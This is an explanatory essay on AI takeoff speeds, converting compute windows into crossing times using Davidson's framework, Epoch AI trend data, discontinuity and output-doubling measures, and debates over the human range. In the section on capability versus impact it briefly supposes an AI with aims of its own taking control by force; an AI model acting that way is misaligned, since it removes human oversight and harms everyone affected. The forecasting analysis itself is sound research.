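# Whether AI reaching human level in many skills at once implies an abrupt takeoff when compute grows smoothly

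## What is the argument, and what would count as an abrupt takeoff?

An AI "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from limited to transformative capability or impact. Researchers have long disagreed about how long it will last. The length matters because governments and firms could adjust during a takeoff of several decades but would have almost no chance to react to one of a few weeks. One argument for an abrupt takeoff is that developers now train a single model on very broad data, and many of its skills improve together. AI might therefore go from human level in a few skills to human level in nearly all of them after a fairly small increase in training resources. Some people conclude that the change will be sudden, while others accept that a small increase could be enough but reject that conclusion.

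### Compute, algorithms and skills

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI used about 5×10^26 FLOP (500 trillion trillion operations) to train Grok 4, a 2025 model. That is the largest total on Epoch's public list.

Numbers this large are easier to count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Two OOMs are a factor of a hundred, and half an OOM is a factor of about three. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard from November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold, or four OOMs, since 2020.

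Developers also find better training methods that reach the same performance with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. He thinks much of the gain comes from better training data, which makes "algorithmic" a slightly misleading word.

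Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, relative to a base year. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) illustrates this with much more conservative figures than Ho's. If one FLOP with 2025 methods does the work of ten with 2020 methods, a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2025 counts as 10^27 FLOP in 2020 terms.

Ranking models by training compute alone can mislead. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, backslashN (2026) relays a statement by Anthropic that its leading models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including the training that follows the first broad phase. That is at most a fifth of the figure for Grok 4, an older model, so such a ranking would place these newer Claude models behind it.

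General pretraining means training one model on broad data, which raises many skills together. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score, gives a rough idea of how close together those skills are. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering in September 2026. The best overall score has lately risen by 14 points a year, so if the two sub-scores share the index's scale, the gap between them equals about five months of progress. Benchmarks only cover skills that testers can score, and other skills may lag much further behind.

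### The inference and the premise it lacks

Laid out in steps, the argument for abruptness is short:

1. General pretraining raises many skills together as effective compute grows.
2. So once AI reaches human level in a few skills, it needs only a small further increase in effective compute to reach human level in nearly all of them.
3. So AI will go from the first condition to the second abruptly.

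The window is the increase in step 2, measured in OOMs. Its width depends on how much more effective compute the hardest skill needs than the easiest. Estimates differ a good deal; Davidson's best guess for a closely related quantity is about four OOMs. Even if the window is narrow, say half an OOM, step 3 does not follow, because step 2 is about compute and step 3 is about time.

What connects them is a rate. If the window is *w* OOMs wide and effective compute grows by *r* OOMs a year, then the crossing time, the calendar time that AI development takes to pass through the window, is

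crossing time = *w* / *r*.

Davidson's own estimate also divides distance by average speed. If the window is half an OOM wide, crossing it takes one year when growth is half an OOM a year, and ten years when growth is a twentieth of an OOM a year. The first two steps don't determine the growth rate, *r*. However tightly bunched the skills were, they would still arrive over a generation if effective compute barely grew.

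The size of the steps between models also matters, because effective compute reaches the public in separate models rather than as a smooth flow. Suppose AI goes from human level in a few skills to human level in nearly all of them within a window of half an OOM of effective compute. If each new flagship model has a tenth of an OOM more effective compute than the last, about five of them will fall within that window, each at human level in more skills than the one before. If each has a whole OOM more, a developer can cross the window in one release, and users would see the whole change at once. The average rate of growth over a decade might be the same in both cases.

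So the argument also needs the premise that effective compute will pass through the window quickly, or in steps about as large as the window itself. This may well be true, but it is an empirical claim about chips, budgets and research, and the bunching of skills is not evidence for it.

People who expect a continuous takeoff make two replies. The first addresses the missing premise by arguing that compute and algorithms improve steadily, so AI can take years to cross even a narrow window. The second, whose best-known defender is the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that weaker systems would already be useful, so much of the economic change would come before AI finished crossing the window. Either reply could be right without the other. AI might take five years to cross but be of little use until the end, so most of the impact would arrive at once. It might also cross in five months,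 after weaker AI had already transformed the economy.

### Three measures of abruptness

Words like "fast" and "slow" have caused a lot of confusion. In *Superintelligence*, as AI Impacts summarises it, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Bostrom was timing the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, but much of the later debate is about progress up to human level. That debate has produced three more exact measures.

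The first compares a jump with the trend before it. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, defines a discontinuity as a particular advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what the past trend would have predicted. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of computer chess, where the ratings of the best programs jumped in 2007 by a little over five years' worth of progress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any cognitive task a human can. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in the history of technology, and the project had verified around five. It excludes cases where a measure rises from zero, such as the number of scooters of a new brand, because the first one would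 count as an infinite jump.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the trend is 14 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would be a single model that beat the trend by 140 points. Because discontinuities are measured relative to the earlier trend, the faster AI has been improving, the larger an advance has to be to count as one.

Christiano's 2018 test is based on world economic output rather than the AI models themselves. Takeoff is slow if output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year one. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than recent growth, since output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, compared with about 3% recently. In the longer *Takeoff speeds report* behind his summary, Davidson restates the idea as a ratio between successive doubling times.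 World output now doubles in about 24 years. If the next doublings took eight years, two years and one year, the ratios would be three, four and two, and he calls a ratio of four or more fast. He estimates that every ratio since 1913 has been below two, and that the ratios for the four doublings before that, which go back to the Middle Ages, were between about two and three.

Davidson's main measure is the calendar time between the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks ("20%-AI"), weighted by their economic value in 2020, and the point when it could readily automate all of them ("100%-AI"). "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to change their workflows, that they could do so within a year if they made it a priority, and that there is enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as the work requires. Davidson admits that the 20% starting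 point is fairly arbitrary. He thought that a single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, and that by 50% the transformation might be largely under way. AI at the 20% mark could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable. In his simulations, the median time between the two points is about three years.

### One trajectory, three verdicts

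The same future can be abrupt by one of these measures and gradual by another. In one hypothetical case, 20%-AI arrives at the start of year 0 and 100%-AI eighteen months later. Developers release new models every month or two, and each improves on the last by about as much as expected from the earlier trend, but firms need time to reorganise. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses an assumption from the essay *A slow takeoff might still look fast* that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so world output is human output plus AI output. Human output starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year, while AI output starts at 1.4 and triples every year.

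| Year | Human output | AI output | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 1.4 | 101.4 |
| 1 | 103.0 | 4.2 | 107.2 |
| 2 | 106.1 | 12.6 | 118.7 |
| 3 | 109.3 | 37.8 | 147.1 |
| 4 | 112.6 | 113.4 | 226.0 |
| 5 | 115.9 | 340.2 | 456.1 |

AI Impacts would find no discontinuity in capability, since no model is ahead of the trend. The takeoff lasts a year and a half on Davidson's measure, about half his median. It is slow by Christiano's test because world output more than doubles between year 0 and year 4, before the first one-year doubling.

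Now suppose the models stay the same but firms adopt them faster, so that AI output grows tenfold a year. World output goes from 101 to 117 in the first year and to 246 in the second. It more than doubles in that second year, after growing by less than a third over the previous four years. The takeoff is now fast by Christiano's test, but the results of the other two tests don't change.

### Steep and discontinuous, capability and impact

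Both versions of this future involve very rapid change but no jump in capability. On a steep, continuous curve, halving the period roughly halves the change, whereas at a discontinuity the whole gain remains however short the period. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) compares steep but continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is dangerously steep even though any two points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height.

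A discontinuity can have little effect. The 2007 jump in computer chess was a discontinuity, but it came a decade after a computer had beaten the human world champion, and it changed little outside chess. A feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, is not a discontinuity in the strict sense. AI Impacts points out that each step in such a loop is only a little faster than the last, although the result could look much like a jump from the outside.

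The difference matters because the two kinds of abruptness pose different dangers. AI Impacts suggests that a large discontinuity is arguably necessary for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Other dangers arise from fast progress even without a discontinuity. Davidson notes that it would leave less time between the first clear warnings and the point of no return, and less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous. A crossing of eighteen months would cause both problems even if no single model came as a surprise.

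AI's capabilities followed the same path in both versions of the imagined future, but its effect on the economy depended on the adoption lag, the time between a system being able to do a job and firms widely using it for that job. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes a takeoff of capabilities from a takeoff of impact and explains how either can be faster than the other. Regulation and safety concerns might delay the use of very capable AI for decades, so that its impact grew slowly even though its capabilities had risen fast. Adoption lags might also shrink as systems improve, so that the impact took less time than the capabilities took to develop. In his extreme case, rules keep AI almost entirely out of the economy until an AI with aims of its own takes control by force.

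World output is therefore an uncertain guide to what AI can do. It tends to lag behind AI's capability, and physical inputs limit it. Davidson thinks that going from 100 billion human-level AIs to a trillion might raise output by much less than a factor of two, because more thinking can't replace the bricks in a house. He thinks AI's impact is probably more important than its capability, but he focuses mostly on capability because fewer things influence it and it is easier to forecast.

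## How long does a given increase in compute take at today's pace?

Turning a window in OOMs into years requires the growth rate of effective compute. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy treats the effective compute of the largest training run as a product of three factors:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

When factors multiply, their growth rates in OOMs add. If all three doubled in a year, effective compute would grow eightfold. A doubling is 0.3 OOMs, so that would be 0.9 OOMs. The full conversion is

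crossing time = *w* / (*a* + *h* + *s*),

where *w* is the window in OOMs and *a*, *h* and *s* are the yearly growth, also in OOMs, of algorithmic efficiency, hardware price-performance and spending.

### Adding up the rate

Davidson estimates that, without help from AI itself, effective compute would grow by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first and 0.4 later. Early growth is faster because developers can devote a rising share of the world's AI chips to a single training run. Once that share stops rising, growth depends on better chips, better algorithms and a global chip budget that he expected to double about every three years. Growth averages about 0.5 OOMs a year over his best-guess window of four OOMs, so crossing it takes eight years. The median in his simulations is three years, mainly because the full model includes AI speeding up its own development.

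More recent figures are much higher. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (0.7 OOMs), with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The two components on its dashboard are training costs, which have risen 3.5-fold a year (0.54 OOMs), and chip performance per dollar, which has risen about 49% a year since 2023 (0.17 OOMs). Ho's guess of a tenfold yearly gain from algorithms adds 1 OOM. The total is about 1.7 OOMs a year, a fiftyfold increase and more than three times Davidson's average.

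Most of the difference between Davidson's and Ho's estimates comes from how fast they assume algorithms improve. Davidson deliberately chose a cautious figure, with algorithmic efficiency doubling about every 2.2 years, or 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. Ho guesses that it improves seven times as fast.

### Four windows at three rates

The table below converts four windows into time at Davidson's average rate, at the current estimate and at a slowed rate of 0.9 OOMs a year. The slowed rate assumes that training compute grows only as fast as worldwide sales of AI computing power, whose growth Epoch AI puts at 2.5-fold a year (0.4 OOMs), and that algorithms improve threefold a year (0.5 OOMs).

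| Window | Davidson's average (0.5 OOMs a year) | Slowed rate (0.9) | Current estimate (1.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 OOMs (2×) | 7 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 1 OOM (10×) | 2 years | 13 months | 7 months |
| 2 OOMs (100×) | 4 years | 2.2 years | 14 months |
| 4 OOMs (10,000×) | 8 years | 4.4 years | 2.4 years |

Each column uses a constant rate, which is a simplification. For a window of two orders of magnitude, Davidson gets two to three years instead of four, because most of that window would fall in the early phase, when he expects fast growth.

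When growth is steady, AI crosses any window smaller than one year's growth in less than a year, without any discontinuity. One year's growth is about a factor of three at 0.5 OOMs a year and a factor of fifty at 1.7 OOMs a year.

### How uncertain the algorithmic figure is

The current estimate depends heavily on the algorithmic term, which researchers don't know precisely. They estimate it in two main ways. They can pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute, and measure how fast the compute required falls from year to year. They can also fit an equation that relates compute, release date and performance across many models.

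Until recently, estimates of algorithmic progress seemed to agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known estimates, all between about threefold and fourfold a year. Newer estimates are mostly higher and vary more. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli Lifland estimates 6.3-fold algorithmic progress and 4.5-fold growth in compute, which together make about 1.45 orders of magnitude a year. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which fits a separate line for each level of capability and takes a weighted average of the slopes.

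Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives reasons not to trust these numbers very far. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so the trend lines are fitted to only a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply an efficiency gain of more than 200 million-fold in a year. One of Ho's papers using the statistical approach assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time, and the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as low as a ninth of the paper's estimate.

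Another problem is that most of these estimates measure how quickly developers can reproduce a capability that some model already has, which is often easier than reaching it for the first time. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. As Ho points out, this greatly reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability but doesn't give the leading developer access to a higher one. Some studies try to leave out distilled models and still find very rapid progress, so distillation can't fully explain the high estimates. Even so, a rate such as 60-fold a year probably overstates how fast the leading models would move through the window.

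Even so, the low estimates are fast by Davidson's standards. Combining the bottom of Ho's 80% range, a doubling each year, with the bottom of Epoch's interval for compute gives 0.9 OOMs a year. The tops of the two ranges give about 2.5. At these rates, a window of one OOM would take about five to thirteen months.

### Algorithmic gains that grow with scale

Adding the three terms assumes that a better algorithm multiplies the value of compute by the same factor in small and huge training runs. A reviewer of Davidson's work disputes this in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, citing the change from LSTMs (older neural networks that process a sequence one step at a time) to transformers, the design behind today's language models.

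The reviewer takes the numbers from a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol of models trained on speech. As compute (*C*) grows, the part of a model's error that training can remove shrinks in proportion to *C* to the power −0.167 for LSTMs and −0.197 for transformers. The two curves meet at *C*₀, about 3.5×10^18 FLOP. Setting the errors equal shows how much compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer:

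*C*(LSTM) / *C*₀ = (*C*(transformer) / *C*₀)^1.18,

where 1.18 is 0.197 divided by 0.167. At 10^24 FLOP the transformer is worth about ten times its compute in LSTM terms. At 10^36 FLOP, Davidson's median guess for the cost of training AGI with 2020 methods, it is worth about 1,400 times. Anyone who measured the advantage at the smaller scale and carried it over to the larger one would be too low by a factor of about 150. The reviewer thinks that three more advances of this kind before AGI could make the error several million-fold.

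Later experiments support the general idea. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models and removed improvements to see how much each had contributed. Most made less than a twofold difference. The exception was the transformer itself. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly loose error target, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one.

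Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the training runs of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes that help more as compute grows: the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. In a run of only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be about twentyfold.

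These results are tentative because the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP and the extrapolation covers more than five further orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out better training data and the reinforcement learning that developers now apply after pretraining. Ho thinks data explains the most recent progress better, since capabilities have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

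If algorithmic gains grow with scale, the effect on crossing time depends on how fast compute grows. With the reviewer's exponent, 0.7 OOMs of extra training compute counts as 0.83 OOMs in LSTM terms, even if nobody has a new idea that year. Part of the apparent algorithmic progress then comes from larger budgets, so a slowdown in compute growth would lower both the compute and algorithmic terms of the sum. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on energy, chips or permits could slow algorithmic progress substantially for this reason.

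Scale also makes the measured growth rate depend on the reference method. The same series of modern models gains 63% in efficiency each year when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with ordinary transformers. The window and the growth rate therefore need the same reference. If the window is the extra compute that today's methods would need, only progress beyond those methods counts towards crossing it. Dividing that window by a rate measured against the methods of 2012 would underestimate the crossing time.

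### Whether the pace can last

The trend in training compute is less certain for the past year and a half than for earlier years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports little data on closed models since early 2025, and the largest training run known to Epoch AI is still Grok 4, from July 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. The fivefold figure is an average since 2020, and growth may already have fallen below it.

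Growth in the total compute that developers own or rent may also slow. Epoch AI argues that investors won't pay for a thousandfold expansion in one go when the returns are so uncertain. They are more likely to fund an expansion of about tenfold, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide again. Each round takes longer than the last, because larger projects need more time between planning a new model and releasing it. A developer can rent $30 million of computing power almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year, and building a very large data centre takes two or three years. At around $300 billion, the industry would need new chip factories, which take four or five years to build.

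Epoch's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. When Epoch made the estimate, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until about 2035. The same increase would then take twice as long, which would halve the average growth rate.

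The delay could be shorter. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with a more typical one to two years, and companies can apply for permits before they have the funding. Epoch AI also expected training runs to keep growing fivefold for another year or two, because developers can move compute from other uses into training.

Spending has not slowed much so far. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Part of this growth comes from taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't continue indefinitely. The two companies used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch calculates that if they start at 20% and expand fourfold a year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, fourfold growth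 would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year from a base of about $1 trillion. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already accelerating the whole economy.

The length of training runs also limits how long compute can keep growing at today's pace. Epoch AI finds that run length has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but that runs longer than about nine months are probably a poor use of money. At that rate, leading developers would reach nine months around 2027. If nothing replaced the lost growth, training compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

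A slowdown of this sort matters much more for a wide window than for a narrow one. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. At 1.7 OOMs a year, AI would cross a window of two OOMs in 14 months, and developers would do most of the training in data centres already under construction when the crossing began. Lead times could delay the start of such a crossing without making it much longer, but they could add years to the crossing of a window of four OOMs or more.

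The growth rate would have to fall a long way to return to Davidson's. If training budgets stopped growing, chips kept improving at their present pace, and algorithmic efficiency only doubled each year, effective compute would still grow by just under 0.5 OOMs a year.

### A check against measured capability

Because effective compute is built from several uncertain estimates, it helps to compare it with what models can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes a statistical method that puts model ability and benchmark difficulty on a single scale, even when two models have never been tested on the same benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method, which doesn't assume that capability rises smoothly with time or compute, so a smooth trend on the index comes from the benchmark results.

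The current trend of 14 points a year has been close to a straight line since it began in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. For models without this kind of reasoning, Epoch AI finds a rise of only 6 points a year, so a gain of 14 points would take more than two years instead of one. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and almost a year later Claude 3 Opus set a new record by less than half a point. Epoch describes the growth of training compute with a single trend across both periods, so the pace of capability changed even though compute grew smoothly.

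In November 2026 the record reached 174, according to Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data. In its newsletter that month, Epoch credited the score to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and put the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 169. A trend of 14 points a year, extended from the first reasoning models, gives about 167 for that date, so Fable 5.2 was roughly seven points, or six months, ahead. Some of this lead may come from a change in method, because Epoch revised the statistical model behind the index on 4 November and had scored GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September. Half a year is a very small jump by AI Impacts' measure.

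The index is a better guide to how fast AI is improving than to how far it still has to go. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

### What steady improvement gives the continuous reply

People who expect a continuous takeoff are right that steady growth produces intermediate systems. On Epoch AI's list, thirteen reasoning models set or extended the record between September 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven or eight weeks. At 1.7 OOMs a year, about four such models would appear during a crossing of one OOM, and researchers could test each before the next arrived. Steady growth also makes it easier for anyone who knows the window and the rate to estimate when the crossing will end.

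Even with steady growth, the crossing could be short, since a window of 0.3 OOMs might contain only one new record-setting model. For the crossing to last at least five years, the window would have to be at least 2.5 OOMs wide at Davidson's average rate, well below his best guess of four. The minimum width rises to 4.5 OOMs at the slowed rate and 8.5 at the current estimate, which is above his plausible range of one to eight. In 2023 it was reasonable to argue that crossing even a fairly narrow window would take years, but a crossing that long would now require a much wider window or a sharp slowdown.

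## How much more compute separates the first human-level skills from nearly all of them?

The width of the window depends on two quantities. The spread across skills is how much more effective compute AI needs to reach human level at the hardest skill than at the easiest. The width within a skill is how much more effective compute AI needs to perform like an expert than like a novice.

General pretraining mainly affects how much the compute needed to reach human level varies between skills. If many skills improve together, they may reach human level at similar amounts of compute. But even then, a model could need a thousand times more compute to go from novice to expert.

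### Five skills, three cases

The table below uses invented figures for five skills. Each entry shows the range of effective compute over which AI goes from matching a novice to matching an expert, in OOMs above the level at which it first matches a novice translator.

| Skill | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.0–0.3 | 0.0–3.0 | 0.0–0.3 |
| Programming | 0.1–0.4 | 0.1–3.1 | 0.8–1.1 |
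| Bookkeeping | 0.2–0.5 | 0.2–3.2 | 1.5–1.8 |
| Graphic design | 0.2–0.5 | 0.2–3.2 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Planning research | 0.3–0.6 | 0.3–3.3 | 3.0–3.3 |
| First novice level to last expert level | 0.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

In case A, the skills lie close together and each has a narrow human range, so AI goes from its first novice-level skill to expert level in all five within 0.6 OOMs of compute. In case B, the skills lie just as close together, but the same progress takes 3.3 OOMs because the human ranges are much wider. Case C also takes 3.3 OOMs, but because the skills are far apart. At the current estimate of 1.7 OOMs a year, AI would need about four months in case A and about two years in cases B and C.

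Cases B and C would look very different at the halfway point. In case B, AI has passed novice level in every skill and expert level in none. In case C, it is an expert translator and programmer and a passable bookkeeper, but worse than a novice at graphic design and at planning research.

If "human level" means the same standard throughout, the width within skills doesn't matter. In case B, AI needs only 0.3 OOMs more compute to go from its first expert-level skill to its last. But people often raise the standard partway through the argument. They may say AI has reached human level in a few skills when it matches an ordinary person, but in nearly all skills only when it can replace professionals. The window is then narrow only if both the spread and the width are small.

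Games give a rough idea of the width, because people and AI can play the same game at several levels of difficulty. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report results for Slay the Spire, a deck-building strategy video game. The best models could barely complete the game at first, but six months later they won more than nine runs in ten at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model wins 20% of runs, while top human players win an estimated 85%. Six months at 1.7 OOMs a year is a little under one OOM, which took AI from roughly novice to competent, but not to expert. This is only one game, and some of the gain may reflect better general computer use.

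### How Davidson arrived at four OOMs

Davidson's gap between 20%-AI and 100%-AI includes both kinds of width, since some paid tasks need only ordinary ability and others need an expert. His report for Open Philanthropy estimates the gap from several pieces of evidence that he considers weak.

The smallest estimate, one to two orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute, comes from biology. In the data Davidson uses, a human brain with 10% more computing power is associated with about five extra IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 successive increases of 10%, so extending the pattern gives about 120 points, which he thinks would be enough to cross the gap. Training a model ten times larger may take about 100 times the compute, or two OOMs, because larger models also need more data. If the better comparison is with the computation a brain does while learning over a lifetime, the estimate is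 one OOM, because a brain ten times larger needs only ten times as much.

Davidson calls the extrapolation heroic. Healthy adult brains differ in size by far less than a factor of ten, so no one has observed most of the range it covers. The method also treats intelligence as a single quantity. An AI much weaker than people overall might still automate many tasks where it has a special advantage, such as a large memory, and the gap would then be wider than two orders of magnitude.

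Davidson's next estimate comes from comparing what two early OpenAI language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, could do. OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as it had used for GPT-2. Davidson guessed that AI might need two more improvements of that size to cross the gap, which would take 90,000 (300 × 300) times as much compute, or about five OOMs. The choice of two is a judgement, and adding or removing one improvement would change the estimate by about 2.5 OOMs.

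Benchmarks allow a more direct comparison between tasks. Davidson extrapolated the results of successive GPT models and estimated that such models would probably solve some language benchmarks with about four orders of magnitude less compute than others. He expected the gap for the whole economy to be larger, because jobs differ in many more ways than language tests do.

The largest estimate of the gap comes from differences in task length. A model might learn some work from examples that each take a few seconds of thought, while other work might require examples that each take months. A month is about 260,000 times as long as ten seconds. If training compute rises in proportion to the length of the examples, and if AI can do 20% of tasks after short training but needs long training for the rest, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude. Both conditions are uncertain, since developers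 may find ways to teach long tasks through shorter ones.

The gap could be smaller, because an AI that can readily do a fifth of all work may need to be nearly as capable as one that can take over whole jobs. Most occupations include some tasks that AI could do, but firms usually have to redesign jobs before they can hand over only those tasks. Davidson's definition of "readily" excludes tasks that would take too much reorganisation.

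He also argued that the gap is smaller than nine orders of magnitude. His median guess for AGI was 10^36 effective FLOP, and he thought that even 10^27, about 300 times the largest training run at the time, wouldn't be enough for AI to perform 20% of tasks.

Davidson settled on about four OOMs based on this evidence, with anything from one to eight possible. He thought that a gap of less than about two would fit poorly with how AI had improved with compute, and that much more than five would fit poorly with the evidence on brains. The median in his simulations was slightly lower, about 3.3 OOMs, because AGI is fairly easy to train in some of them, and the gap can't be larger than the whole distance from current AI to AGI.

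### Should the estimate be an average or a minimum?

One of Davidson's reviewers thinks he may have underestimated the gap. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer compares intellectual work to a landscape. Each region's area represents the size of its market, and its altitude represents how hard the work is for AI compared with economically competitive humans, in orders of magnitude. As AI improves, it covers the land like a rising tide, an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec. The gap is the difference in altitude between the highest and lowest points.

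On this view, progress within one domain is the wrong evidence for estimating the compute gap. AI had already passed through the whole human range in many domains but had barely entered it in others. The distance from beginner to champion in the board game Go could be much too large an estimate of the gap, because only the very best players earn a living from the game and the rest of the range has little economic value. It could also be much too small, because some other job may be far harder for AI than Go.

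The reviewer accepts the evidence from brain size, but only as a minimum for the extra compute needed, and possibly a very loose one. People with an IQ of 85 can do some paid work, and other jobs require progressively more intelligence, so AI has to cover at least that range. Jobs also differ in how hard they are for machines compared with people. Overcoming both kinds of difficulty should take more compute than raising AI's general intelligence alone.

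The same reasoning weakens the popular argument that AI could become much more capable after a small increase in scale, as the comparison between humans and chimpanzees might suggest. Humans seem far more capable than chimps, even though our brains are only a few times larger. The reviewer replies that a scaled-up primate brain would probably overtake us in most skills at about the same point because it is built like ours. AI is built differently, so its skills may overtake ours at very different points.

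If several arguments each give a minimum for the gap, the highest minimum applies, not the average. If one shows that the gap is at least two OOMs and another shows that it is at least four, the gap must be at least four. The reviewer would give most weight to the benchmark evidence, because it compares different tasks, and would treat its four OOMs as a minimum. Skills that AI must learn by trial and error might need more than four further OOMs. If these differences add up, the easiest language task and the hardest trial-and-error task could be more than eight OOMs apart.

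The point about minimums is sound, but four OOMs may not be a minimum for the gap that Davidson defined. The reviewer measures from the easiest task to the hardest, whereas Davidson starts once AI can do a fifth of tasks, which already include the easiest. The argument for abruptness also concerns nearly all skills, so it leaves out the hardest. A few unusually easy or hard tasks could account for much of the distance between the extremes.

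The reviewer would halve Davidson's estimate from brain size, from two orders of magnitude to one. The estimate assumes that a larger human brain needs more training data, and the reviewer knows of no evidence for this within a species. The reviewer also objects to shrinking the gap on the grounds that jobs are hard to automate in part. A smaller gap and a delay while firms reorganise would both shorten takeoff, but events could unfold quite differently in each case.

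Overall, the reviewer doesn't expect a slow takeoff. A new way of prompting or combining models might bring AI to human level in nearly all skills within a few years, however large the compute gap would have been under steady progress. The wider estimate of that gap matters only if AI continues to improve roughly as Davidson's model assumes.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

A much older claim about the human range has influenced the debate more than any of these estimates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made it in *My Childhood Role Model*, a May 2008 essay. He drew a scale of intelligence with a mouse and a chimp on the left, the "village idiot" and Einstein close together a little further along, and a lot of empty space to their right for minds far beyond any human. People usually picture a shorter scale, with the village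 idiot at one end and Einstein at the other.

Yudkowsky argued that the distance between the village idiot and Einstein is "tiny, in the space of brain designs". Their brains have the same parts, such as a prefrontal cortex and a cerebellum, and differ by minor genetic changes at most. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky replied in the essay that the right-hand side was for things like a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet.

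The essay doesn't estimate how much compute or time AI would need to get from one person's level to the other's. Two brains can share a design even if an AI developer needs vastly more training to match one than the other. Still, many readers took the diagram to mean that AI would pass through the human range almost at once. Their reading fitted other things Yudkowsky wrote at the time. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he said that AI was likely to make a fast, local leap in capability at some point, with "fast" meaning weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

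In 2025 someone wrote on X that the idea of a small gap between the village idiot and Einstein had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism". He later confirmed that he meant the time AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He hadn't changed his mind about how much room there is above human intelligence.

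In his defense, he also wrote that the transition had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. He added that his opponents had rarely made a clear bet against him on the question, and that he had won the one they did make, which was apparently about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

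Seven percent of 75 years is about five years, which is short compared with the history of AI but much longer than weeks or hours. Compute has recently grown much faster than it did for most of those 75 years, so a five-year gap doesn't show that the compute window is narrow. Five years of growth comes to 8.5 OOMs at 1.7 OOMs a year, which is more than the top of Davidson's range, and to 2.5 OOMs at his own average of 0.5 OOMs a year.

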